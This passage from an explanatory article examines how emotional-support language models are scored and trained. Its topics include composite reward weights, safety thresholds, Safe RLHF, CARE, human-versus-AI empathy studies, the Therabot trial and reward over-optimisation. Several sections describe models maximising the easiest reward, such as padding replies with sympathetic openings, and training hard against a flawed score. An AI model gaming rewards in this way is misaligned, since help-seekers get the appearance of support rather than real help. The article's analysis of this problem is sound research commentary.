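The ordinary composite ranks the replies A, C, B, the same order as warmth alone, although harmlessness has the larger weight. The replies differ in harmlessness by at most 0.2 points, which changes the composite by 0.12, while the largest difference in warmth changes it by 0.60. This is probably common in practice. If most models avoid insults and dangerous suggestions nearly all the time, their harmlessness scores will cluster near 5 and barely affect the ranking. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about turning written music into computer programs, warns of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the scores that vary most can dominate the total.

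A common remedy is to adjust the scores for their spread before applying the weights, by subtracting the candidates' average score for each quality and dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) does this within the group of responses the model writes to one message, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises scores to stop one scale from overwhelming the others. In the last column of the table, B overtakes C, so harmlessness now has roughly the influence its weight was meant to give it. But if the harmlessness scores differed only because the judge is slightly inconsistent, the adjustment has magnified noise and given it 60% of the weight.

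### A harmful reply with a high average

Suppose one reply to the message about the father is warm, personal and clear, and ends by recommending a few drinks every night to get to sleep. GPT-4o gives it 5 on six of PsyCoPref's principles and 1 on avoiding harm. A second reply is plain but safe, with 3 on six principles and 5 on avoiding harm. Their averages are:

harmful reply: (6 × 5 + 1) / 7 = 4.43

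safe reply: (6 × 3 + 5) / 7 = 3.29

The gap is 1.14, and PsyCoPref keeps training pairs with a gap of at least 1, so the harmful reply enters the dataset as the chosen response.

The rule allows a pair like this, but such pairs may be rare or absent in the dataset. A judge that detected the advice about drinking would probably lower some of the other scores too.

A much larger weight on avoiding harm would help. If that weight is w and the other six principles share the rest equally, the harmful reply scores 5 − 4w and the safe one 3 + 2w. The harmful reply scores higher until w reaches one third. Because the two scores must differ by at least one point, the pair drops out of the dataset once w passes one sixth, and the safe reply becomes the chosen one only when w reaches one half. At that weight, a one-point error in the judge's harm score cancels a one-point lead on all six other principles.

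### Rules that limit the trade-off

The harmful reply wins through compensation, in which high scores on some qualities make up for a low score on another. Several rules restrict this. They treat the same two replies as follows:

| Rule | Harmful reply | Safe reply | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Equal average | 4.43 | 3.29 | Harmful |
| Geometric mean of the 1-to-5 scores | 3.97 | 3.23 | Harmful |
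| Product after rescaling each score to 0–1 | 0 | 0.016 | Safe |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | Safe |
| At least 3 on harm, then equal average | Excluded | 3.29 | Safe |

Multiplying scores, as EmpRL did with its three probabilities, penalises any low score. But a product only gives firm protection against harm if the worst possible score is zero. The geometric mean, which is the seventh root of the product here, still favours the harmful reply because a score of 1 leaves the product of the other scores unchanged. If the scores are rescaled so that the lowest possible score is zero, the harmful reply gets zero and loses. However, a kind reply with one bad suggestion then gets the same zero as plain abuse, and a single mistake by the judge can reduce a good reply's combined score to zero.

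Scoring each reply by its lowest score is even simpler, but it ignores the other six. A reply with 3s throughout ties with one that has six 5s and a 3 for clarity, so training does not teach the model to prefer the second. The lowest of seven scores is also more likely than the others to be an error.

A threshold method excludes replies that score below a set minimum on one quality and ranks the rest as usual. This suits a quality such as safety, where falling short is unacceptable but going well beyond the minimum adds little. The weakness is the sharp cut-off. With a minimum of 3, a reply scoring 2.9 is excluded, while one scoring 3.0 is treated the same as one scoring 5. If every candidate reply to a message falls below the minimum, that message produces no pair.

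ESCRAG-R1 requires the chosen reply to be at least as good as the rejected one on all seven measures. It would discard this pair because each reply is better on at least one measure. This prevents the harmful reply from being chosen, but it also removes an example of dangerous advice in warm wording, which is the kind of example the model should be trained on.

In reinforcement learning, thresholds can also stop a model from concentrating on the easiest reward. According to *GDPO*, a model often maximises that reward whatever weights the developer sets. For example, adding a sympathetic opening is much easier than working out what a stranger needs, so a model trained on both could improve only its openings. *GDPO* therefore gives the easier reward only once the harder one reaches a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the prioritised goal than models trained with only a larger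 weight on it. The experiments didn't concern emotional support, but a developer could similarly withhold points for warmth until a reply has dealt with a risk of suicide.

### Constrained training

*Safe RLHF* (2023) puts the limit on harm into the training objective. The researchers collected people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used the first set to train a reward model, R, and the second to train a cost model, C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Training then aims for the highest average R, provided that the average C is no higher than a limit, d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise, leaving aside the KL penalty, as the average of

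R − λ × (C − d)

This looks like a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on harm, but λ changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls when the average cost is below it. Suppose d is 0, λ is 1, and each update adds half the excess cost to λ. An average cost of 0.4 raises λ to 1.2, and one of −0.4 lowers it to 0.8. The developer sets a limit on harm and doesn't have to guess which weight will meet it.

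However, the limit applies only to the average cost. The Safe RLHF researchers first applied it to every response, then relaxed it because it is hard to guarantee that all possible responses are safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. By that definition, a model can stay within an average limit of zero and still write unsafe replies. If 95 replies have a cost of −0.2 and five have a cost of 3, the average is −0.04, which is within the limit.

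Those five replies could all go to people in crisis. Only 2% of the messages in PsyCoPref concern crisis and safety, so a model could answer all of them badly without changing the average much. A developer who trains on similar messages would need a separate limit for crisis and safety messages.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit even on average, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

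The main drawback of this approach is that it needs a second set of labels and usually a second model, which must also detect the relevant harms. A cost model trained mostly on insults and dangerous instructions might not flag a gentle reply that agrees with a delusion.

### Rewards for feelings and unmet needs

*RLVER* (2025) uses a single emotion score as the reward, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights for separate qualities. A language model plays a help-seeker and scores the character's emotion, so training needs no human labels. The score still reflects a trade-off between warmth and advice, but the developer can't see or set the weights.

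RLVER calls these emotion rewards "verifiable" because a self-consistent simulator generates them, but they may not match what a real person would feel. The trained model did as well as leading commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark, though that test also uses simulated users whose emotions respond to the conversation, so it measures the same skill that the training rewarded.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used a sum of two parts:

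reward = empathy + human-likeness

Each part is either 0 or 1. A reply earns the empathy point if a trained judge prefers it to a reference reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and rated 3 out of 5. It earns the other point if a second judge decides that a person probably wrote it. The two parts can't differ in scale, but they can still compensate for each other. A cold reply that sounds human earns one point, as does a kind reply that sounds like a machine. (The researchers' account of their data suggests that casual chat earned only the human-likeness reward.)

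One of the component scores can be unreliable, depending on which model produces it. When the researchers asked general-purpose models whether a person or a machine had written a line, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%, about the same as guessing. The two judges that the researchers trained for the task were right about 90% of the time. Adding GPT-5's verdict to an empathy score would mostly have added noise.

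The researchers trained the empathy judge with a reward that multiplied its reasoning score by its score for picking the better reply. A wrong choice scored zero, so the judge got no reward for good reasoning unless it also chose correctly. The judge's performance on held-out data kept improving with this reward, but eventually got worse when the researchers rewarded the choice alone.

The final evaluation combines a score from the simulated conversations with one from a panel of language models. The paper describes the weights as balanced, 50/50, but its formula uses 0.6 for the first score and 0.4 for the second. A model with 90 on the first and 60 on the second would get 75 by the description and 78 by the formula. This small difference could change the order of two closely matched models.

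Some of the same researchers later tried to reward meeting the help-seeker's particular needs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, represent those needs as three numbers: x for having one's situation understood, y for having one's feelings recognised, and z for help in moving forward. Zero means that the need is fully met. An LLM judge updates the numbers after each reply, and the reward is the resulting fall in distance from zero:

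distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose the three needs are 3, 4 and 0, which gives a distance of 5. A reply that reduces the second need by 2 lowers the distance to 3.61 and earns a reward of 1.39. A reply that reduces the first need by 2 lowers the distance to 4.12 and earns 0.88. The same reduction earns more on the larger need, so the effective weights shift as the person's needs change. By this formula, unwanted help can earn a negative reward. If a reply moves the third number from 0 to 2, the distance rises to 5.39 and the reward is −0.39.

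An improvement on one need can still offset a worsening on another. A reply that cuts the second need from 4 to 1 while raising the first from 3 to 4 also gets 0.88.

The researchers trained models on 727 simulated scenarios in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, played the help-seeker and judged the replies. They adapted this setup from EMPA, a benchmark of simulated support conversations. On EMPA, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 15.7 to 58.2, while training with one total reward per conversation raised it only to 28.2. On EQ-Bench, a test from another source that resembles the training less, the same model improved only from 54.5 to 55.8.

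Replacing the training judge with either of two other language models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But all three judges used the same theory of what people need.

### CARE: weights that change during the conversation

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PsyCoPref's principles should ideally have different weights for different clinical cases. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, change the weights at every turn of the conversation. Their method, CARE, uses the same three kinds of support as MICA, which they call cognitive, affective and proactive empathy.

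Before each reply, a model called the rubric generator reads the conversation so far. It writes a rubric, which contains a weight for each kind of empathy and specific criteria for judging the next reply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then scores the candidate replies on each criterion. The reward is:

reward = w(cog) × s(cog) + w(aff) × s(aff) + w(pro) × s(pro)

Each s is the reply's average score on the criteria for that kind of empathy, and the three weights add up to 1. All candidate replies to the same message are scored with the same rubric, and the next turn has a new rubric.

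In one of the researchers' examples, a parent takes a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the cognitive, affective and proactive weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. In another, someone has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond, and the weights are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Suppose response A scores 4, 5 and 2 on the three kinds of empathy, and response B scores 3, 3 and 5. With equal weights, they tie at 3.67. The parent's weights put A ahead, 3.95 to 3.50, while the leaking-pipe weights put B ahead, 3.90 to 3.35. CARE could therefore favour A when a help-seeker says that everyone else has moved on, and B two turns later when the same person asks what to tell their manager tomorrow.

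The researchers trained the rubric generator in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate about 1,500 rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for conversations from ESConv and a second collection, MINT, and that two other language models had checked. In the second, it trained on about 2,800 human-labeled preference pairs. To create these pairs, the researchers cut off conversations between human users and dialogue models partway through and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the next reply. Three annotators judged each pair, and the reply that the majority preferred became the chosen response.

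These labels are better than those in most datasets of this kind. The chosen replies average 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so it's hard to tell them apart by length. But the annotators weren't the people in the conversations, and the majority vote leaves out any disagreement among the annotators.

In this second stage, the generator earned a reward for writing rubrics that favoured the chosen reply:

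generator's reward = preference + 0.1 × alignment + 0.3 × format

For the preference part, an LLM judge scores both replies on every criterion. For each criterion, the formula divides the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one by 0.7 and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It then averages the results within each kind of empathy and applies the rubric's weights. On the rubrics' 0-to-5 scale, a one-point lead counts as 0.89 and a four-point lead as almost exactly 1, so a large lead on one criterion can't make up for small losses on several others of similar weight.

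The alignment part starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for each of two rules the generator breaks. The generator must give the highest weight to the kind of empathy that the chosen reply used most, and it must not rank a kind missing from that reply above one that is present. The format part is 1 if the rubric has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

On 166 held-out pairs, the untrained generator's rubrics favoured the reply that people had preferred 49.3% of the time and the other reply 36.8% of the time. Training improved these figures to 59.4% and 29.1%, with ties in the rest, but the rubrics still often favoured the reply people had not preferred.

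Huang and colleagues then substituted CARE's reward for the original rewards in RLVER and MICA, keeping each system's training method. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each way and tested the results on EMPA with three judges:

| Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 15.38 | 15.95 | 22.97 |
| RLVER | 26.05 | 14.65 | 19.19 |
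| MICA, as reproduced by the CARE team | 52.10 | 28.11 | 25.42 |
| MICA with CARE's reward | 94.84 | 81.20 | 36.70 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 95.77 | 83.54 | 38.44 |

The RLVER-based version scores 95.77, 83.54 or 38.44 depending on the judge. The most generous judge belongs to the same family as the model that scored replies during training, so CARE may have learned to write replies that DeepSeek models score highly. That can't fully explain its results, because CARE beats every baseline under all three judges and its lead over MICA is largest under Gemini, at 55 points. On the other two benchmarks, SentientBench and EQBench3, Gemini gave this version higher scores than DeepSeek did. The evidence that CARE improves on the earlier rewards is fairly strong, at least in simulated conversations, but how good the resulting model is remains unclear because the judges' scores range from 38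 to 96.

The researchers also removed parts of CARE one at a time and tested the RLVER-based version on SentientBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. The score fell from 91.41 to 64.20 with equal weights, and to 41.62 with the same six criteria at every turn. Choosing criteria for each reply therefore mattered more than choosing their weights. Without the second stage of the generator's training, the score was 28.21. Human preferences seem to have made a large difference, although it is surprising that rubrics only somewhat better at predicting them could triple the score.

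In a blind test, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology read three models' replies to the same messages and picked the best. Excluding ties, they chose the RLVER-based version of CARE in 224 of 435 cases (51.5%, compared with a third by chance), MICA in 104 and RLVER in 107. MICA had scored about twice as high as RLVER on EMPA under two of the judges, but the annotators, who read single replies, chose the two about equally often. MICA's advantage may only appear over a whole conversation, or EMPA may measure something that readers don't value.

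In the EQBench3 results, higher scores on other qualities compensated for lower warmth. The RLVER-based version of CARE scored higher overall than MICA under all three judges, by between 2.6 and 7.7 points. Its warmth score was lower than MICA's under all three, at 9.96 against 11.18 under DeepSeek, 7.22 against 9.27 under Gemini and 7.78 against 10.56 under GPT-5.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that CARE mainly improves the substance of support rather than its surface style. They may be right, but a help-seeker who mostly wanted warmth would probably prefer MICA despite its lower overall score.

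The weights also vary less than the examples suggest. On average, affective empathy has the highest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtakes it at around the eighth turn. The conversations used to train the supporter were only eight turns long, so its training barely covered the later priorities. Proactive empathy, which includes the practical help in B, remains a fairly minor part of the rubrics on average.

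CARE doesn't prevent the problem with the harmful reply either, because its reward is still a weighted average and none of the three kinds of empathy covers safety. The generator could write a criterion about harm when a conversation calls for one, but the rubrics it learned from average about eight criteria, so that criterion would typically count for around an eighth of the score, slightly less than in PsyCoPref. A developer would therefore still need a separate safety threshold.

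## Do high scores mean that people get the support they want?

Even a composite score with sensible weights and a firm safety threshold may measure the wrong thing. A high score for response A could stand for any of four facts about it:

| What the score may stand for | Who can report it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How empathic the reply looks | Anyone who reads it | At once |
| How supported the help-seeker feels | The help-seeker | After reading it |
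| What the help-seeker would choose | The help-seeker | Before or after the conversation |
| Whether the help-seeker is better off | The help-seeker, or a clinician with a questionnaire | Weeks later |

Most of the scores described so far measure how empathic a reply looks. Developers hope that a high-scoring reply would also make someone feel supported and do them some good. There is some doubt about this, since the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study could barely predict how recipients had rated the replies they received.

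### Fitting the support to the need

Psychologists met a similar problem when they studied support between people. According to Goldsmith (2010), in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, studies have seldom found convincing or consistent evidence that kind words protect people from stress, even though this seems obvious. One explanation is that early researchers treated bereaved, ill and unemployed people as if they were all under the same kind of stress, and overlooked whether the support fitted the need.

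The optimal matching hypothesis holds that support helps only to the extent that its type matches the demands of the situation. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* credits the idea to Cohen and Hoberman (1983) and to Cutrona and Russell (1990). Carolyn Cutrona also set out the model in *Stress and social support: in search of optimal matching* (1990). *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults*, which applies the theory to online posts, lists five types of support. For the person whose father died, they might look like this:

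- Emotional support offers comfort and understanding, as A does.
- Esteem support might point out that the person has kept working for months while grieving.
- Informational support gives advice, as B does.
- Tangible support is practical help, such as covering a shift.
- Network support gives a sense of belonging, perhaps through a group for people who have lost a parent.

A language model could draft the email asking for leave, but it can't cover the shift.

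The help-seeker has no control over the father's death, which favours comfort, but has some control over the trouble with the manager, which favours advice. The message contains both problems, so the theory doesn't settle whether A or B is better. The evidence for the theory is also mixed, since some studies found the effects it predicts and others did not (Batenburg and Das, 2014, *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*).

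A related idea is that support should match what the person wants, whatever is causing their stress. *From exercise dose to social dose*, a review of group exercise programmes meant to reduce loneliness, gives the example of advice that backfires because the person needed validation.

Suppose two people send the message about the father. The first has already arranged leave and has had many practical suggestions from friends, but nobody has asked about the father. The second talks about the father with a sister every evening, but has told nobody at work and is afraid of losing the job. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first person gives reply A a 5 and reply B a 2, and the second does the reverse, so both replies average 3.5.

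A judge that reads only the message has to rank A and B the same way for both people, so it will be wrong for one of them. Weights that change by turn, as in CARE, help only after the person has revealed what they need. A supporter could ask, "Would you like to talk about him, or work out what to say to your manager?" If both people gave that question a 4, its average score would be higher than A's or B's, although each person would still prefer one of the other replies.

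Some people want something that neither A nor B provides. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions about using chatbots for support, describes people looking for companionship, ways of coping, and help thinking about moral or spiritual questions. A grieving person who wants to talk about whether there is an afterlife would get little from a workplace plan.

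### A comforting reply that didn't reduce distress

Batenburg and Das tested matching in an experiment that also separated liking a reply from benefiting from it. Their 115 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent 15 minutes writing about a stressful event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the others wrote about the event's consequences and what they might gain from it, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal.

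Participants then received a comforting reply, a reappraising reply or no reply. The researchers had written the replies in advance but presented them as coming from another participant. In the comforting reply, the writer claimed to have been through something similar and to understand how it must have felt. In the reappraising reply, the writer admired how the person had dealt with the situation and stressed the importance of learning from it.

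The researchers expected comfort to work best for people who had written about their emotions. Instead, the reappraising reply lowered those people's distress compared with either comfort or silence. Neither reply affected people who had already written in a reappraising way. Participants still rated the comforting reply positively, so it would have counted as good support in a dataset built from their ratings.

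This study was small, and it used the same stock comforting message after every story. A message that mentioned the person's own situation might have worked better. Nearly half the participants also wrote about events from about two or more years earlier. Someone whose father died recently might find it insulting to be told that learning from experience is important. The study also measured distress minutes after the reply, so its results don't show who was better off a month later.

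### The effect of knowing who wrote it

Outside observers tend to rate AI replies highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 people read personal stories and compared the replies. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than replies from selected ordinary people and trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

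The result is less simple when the person rating the reply is the one who needs support. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from a person or an AI. The replies were labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that the AI replies scored higher on every measure, including how heard participants felt. But replies from either source scored higher when participants believed a human had written them.

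*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, unprompted, that their supposedly human supporter had used AI. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

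The label had a modest effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of "human" advice would be higher than one of "AI" advice about 58% of the time.

The label also seems to affect ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. In the second experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), believing that advice came from an AI lowered ratings of its overall quality and its emotional empathy. It did not lower ratings for every kind of empathy the researchers measured, which included understanding the person and being motivated to help. People with a more favourable attitude to AI gave higher ratings throughout, so the scores partly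 reflected the raters' own attitudes.

Rubin and colleagues found that labelling replies as AI-written lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. An uneven drop like this can harm a preference dataset by changing the order of replies, whereas an equal drop for every AI reply would leave the order unchanged. Suppose A scores 4.5 and B scores 4.2 when people believe a human wrote them. If knowing that a machine wrote them takes 0.5 off A and 0.1 off B, B comes out ahead, 4.1 to 4.0.

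That matters for datasets such as PsyCoPref, whose prompt told GPT-4o that the candidate responses came from different psychotherapists. GPT-4o may or may not share people's bias, but its labels are for responses presented as a human professional's, while people who use a model trained on those labels will know that a machine is answering.

### Choosing a human, rating the AI higher

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would answer. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of situations and picked a human or an AI to respond to each. In one situation, they arrived to visit their father and found that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received real replies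 to up to two of them.

| Study | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Imagined suffering | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3. Imagined events, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 and 0.21 |
| 4. Participants' own lives | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 and 0.26 |

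The researchers call this the AI empathy choice paradox, since people preferred human replies but rated the AI replies higher. The size of the ratings gap depends a lot on which human replies are used for comparison. In the first study, five undergraduate assistants each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people, so the replies were unlikely to be their best work. The gap was much smaller when the human replies were carefully selected, and when a stranger replied to a participant's real situation.

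People also differ more than averages show. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly.

The experiment's design may partly explain the paradox. Participants read an AI reply only after choosing the AI, so all the AI ratings came from occasions when they wanted one. The experiment couldn't show how they would have rated an AI reply after choosing a human.

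### When people don't get the supporter they chose

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, told them whether it was an AI or a person, and gave them five minutes to exchange messages. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

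Including an initial survey, the three studies recruited 1,951 people. After exclusions, 944 had shared an experience in one of the two conversation experiments:

| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had chosen an AI | 358 | 258 |
| Had chosen a human | 171 | 157 |

People who chose an AI and got one rated their conversations highest. They rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who chose an AI but got a human. The differences were about the same when they were compared with people who chose and got a human. People who chose a human but got an AI did not give statistically significantly higher empathy ratings than people who talked to a human. They did report somewhat more satisfaction, so "better only when chosen" slightly overstates the result. Among people who talked to a human, getting their choice made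 no significant difference.

The researchers also had a language model rate the empathy in the AI's messages. Its ratings did not differ between conversations with people who had chosen the AI and those with people who hadn't, although one group had a clearly better experience.

The randomisation was good but imperfect. When the system couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it switched the participant to the AI, and technical problems and dropouts removed more people from the human group. Shi and colleagues report that including everyone who had a conversation didn't change the results much.

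A more important limit is that the researchers randomised which partner people got but not which one they preferred. People who choose an AI may simply like AI more, so the experiment doesn't show that giving someone a choice improves their conversation. Getting a preferred partner also can't explain why AI replies scored higher in many earlier studies, because most of those studies hid the source of the replies.

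Participants' beliefs suggest why the choice mattered. People who chose the AI thought it would be almost as supportive as a human and much less judgmental. People who chose a human expected similar judgment from both but far more support from the human. Fear of being judged is hard to score from the wording of a reply because the same sentence may feel safer coming from a machine than from a colleague.

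Participants' choices varied with the question. Between 63% and 76% of participants in these studies chose the AI, whereas Wenger and colleagues' participants tended to choose humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people worry more about being judged than a single written reply does. When they asked a different group about discussing personal issues, without specifying that the human would be a stranger, 82.1% said they would choose a human and 25.4% said they would choose an AI (participants answered separately about each). Many were probably thinking of a friend or a therapist.

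### Preferences that move

Talking to an AI also made people more likely to want one next time. After the five-minute conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred both among people who had originally chosen a human and among those who had chosen the AI. People who asked for a human and got one reported less emotional support than they had expected, which probably made them less likely to choose a human again.

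The researchers ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing. In the personal group, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among people who chose their own topics, the share who would choose an AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%. Neither share changed much in the impersonal group.

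People's preferences also tended to shift further towards the AI when it expressed more empathy or affection, or validated their feelings more often. The AI's expressions of empathy were the strongest predictor that someone would no longer choose a human. These are correlations, and people who were already warming to the AI may have prompted it to express more empathy. The final sample included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The preferences were survey answers, so participants may not have changed whom they actually turned to.

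Users' choices are an unstable measure for developers, because a rising share of users who choose the model could mean that it supports them better, or only that they have got used to it. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage people to contact supportive humans in their lives as well. Training a model only to win the next choice would do little to teach it to do this.

### Therabot: measuring symptoms

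A developer can measure later benefit directly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot fine-tuned on dialogues written to follow established therapeutic practice. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot (106 people) or join a waiting list (104). For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot. They then had access without prompts for another four weeks.

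After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, and some would have improved anyway. All three groups also improved significantly more than the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, which is better evidence that Therabot helped.

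Because the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, its results don't show which part of the chatbot helped. Daily prompts, the expectation of getting better and the chance to write about one's problems could each account for some of the improvement. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said the results were comparable to outpatient cognitive therapy, but the trial had no therapy group. Heinz and colleagues call for future trials to compare the chatbot with an active alternative and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

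Staff also stepped in 15 times during the trial over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Both numbers are small for a group who sent more than 25,000 messages, but the trial tested the chatbot under human supervision. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

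The trial shows that researchers can measure whether a chatbot's users get better. It doesn't test training on ranked responses, because everyone in the Therabot group used the same chatbot and the trial didn't compare versions trained with and without rankings. A direct test would randomly assign help-seekers to a model with supervised fine-tuning only or to the same model after further training on preference pairs, and compare their symptoms. If raters preferred the second model but its users recovered no faster, its higher scores would not have reflected greater benefit.

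Without a comparison group, even careful follow-up leaves the cause of any improvement uncertain. Malgaroli and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot feasibility study that tracked 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, measuring their symptoms every two weeks and again at ten weeks. People often start using such a chatbot when they feel worst, so many would probably improve over ten weeks even without it.

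### The case for rough scores

Training only on outcomes, without scores, would be close to impossible. In *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025), Jacobson said that Therabot took a team of over 100 people five and a half years and more than 100,000 hours of work. Most of that time presumably went into building the chatbot, but the trial still needed eight weeks to produce one result per person. If someone sends 260 messages and feels better at the end, a developer can't tell from that result which replies helped.

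Outcomes are noisy as well. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

people per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For a medium difference of 0.5, the rule gives 64 people per group, the same number Shi and colleagues calculated for their experiments. Two versions of the same model will probably differ by much less. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. Xiao and colleagues compared 21 ways of pairing responses. Testing how each one affects symptoms, with 400 people per group, would take 8,400 people in distress.

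A score that only weakly predicts users' ratings can still be useful. Scores from the model that Shayegani and colleagues trained had a correlation of 0.43 with users' ratings of empathy. If scores follow a bell curve and the same correlation holds among candidate responses to one message, choosing the highest-scoring of four would raise the expected user rating by about 0.44 standard deviations. That would be a worthwhile gain for very little effort. However, the correlation came from comparing whole conversations and may well be lower among similar replies.

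Scores are more reliable when they are used only to remove bad replies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the others. It removes 40 harmful replies and about 48 acceptable ones, which cuts the harmful share from 5% to about 1.1%. The judge doesn't have to predict which of two acceptable replies a grieving person would prefer, but it does have to recognise the harm in question. Gemini agreed poorly with experts about dismissive replies, so this ability can't be assumed.

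Feeling supported also has some value whether or not it changes a symptom score. People want to feel understood, even if only for an evening, and they may stop asking for help if they feel dismissed. A developer can save the expensive trials for the few models that help-seekers already rate highly.

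## What happens when a model is trained hard against an approximate score?

A score that only loosely tracks what people want is still useful for picking one reply out of four. But a single training run can score a hundred thousand replies and shift the model towards the higher-scoring ones after each batch, so a flaw in the score that rarely mattered among four replies can affect most of what the model writes.

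This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How quickly that happens depends on the kind of errors in the score.

### Random errors and harmful habits

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 replies scores about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the reply's true quality is about 1.25.

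The score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two, but the improvement is real and keeps growing. The best-scoring of 1,000 replies has a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

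Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, the fraction would drop from a half to a fifth. The best of 16 replies would then score 3.9 but have a quality of only 0.8, which is still better than choosing at random.

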